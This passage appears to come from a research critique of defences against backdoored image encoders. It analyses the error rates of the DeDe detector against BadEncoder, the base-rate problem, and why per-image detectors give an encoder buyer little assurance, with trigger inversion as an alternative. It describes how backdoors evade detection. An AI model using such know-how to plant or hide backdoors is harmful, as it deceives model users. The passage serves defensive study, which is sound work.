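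DeDe's reported error rates may be lower than a defender could achieve. For BadEncoder, it caught 93.1 percent of triggered images and wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of clean ones. The two rates add up to almost exactly 100 percent for all five attacks when the decoder was trained on the same dataset. Half of the test images had triggers, so this pattern would appear if the cut-off were chosen to flag exactly half of the images. A defender can't choose the cut-off that way without knowing how many images have triggers. This doesn't affect the AUC values in the table, which don't depend on the cut-off.

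Even with those error rates, if 1 percent of images carried BadEncoder's trigger, only 12 percent of the images that DeDe flagged would have it.

BackdoorIDS, TrojanDec and DEFUSE also check one image at a time. These checks can protect a running service, but they give a buyer little help in choosing an encoder. The buyer's test images are presumably clean, so a backdoored encoder would behave normally on them. If the detector flags nothing, the encoder may be clean, or none of the test images may have contained the trigger.

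The buyer also could not conclude from a few alarms that the encoder is backdoored, because DeDe flags some clean images too. The buyer would need to know how many alarms to expect from a clean encoder. Hou and colleagues report DeDe's results only for backdoored encoders, so they provide no such baseline.

The buyer could try to activate the backdoor by adding likely triggers to the test images. White squares would be easy to try, but there are far too many possible patterns, colors and positions to test them all. Trigger inversion is meant to find the right trigger when the buyer doesn't know it in advance.
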